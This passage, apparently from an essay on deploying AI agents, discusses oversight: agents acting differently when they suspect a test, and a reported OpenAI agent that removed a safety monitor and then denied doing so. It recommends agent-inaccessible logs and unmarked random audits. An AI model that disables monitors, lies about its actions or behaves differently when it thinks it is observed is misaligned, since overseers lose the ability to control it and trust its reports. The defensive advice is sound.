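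An agent might also behave differently when it takes a task for a test. This is presumably why OpenAI wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model should treat its side effects as real even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An office that relies on measured results should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't reach them and continue to check a random sample of claims without marking which ones. After any substantial change to the model or its tools, the office should move the system back a stage and start counting again.
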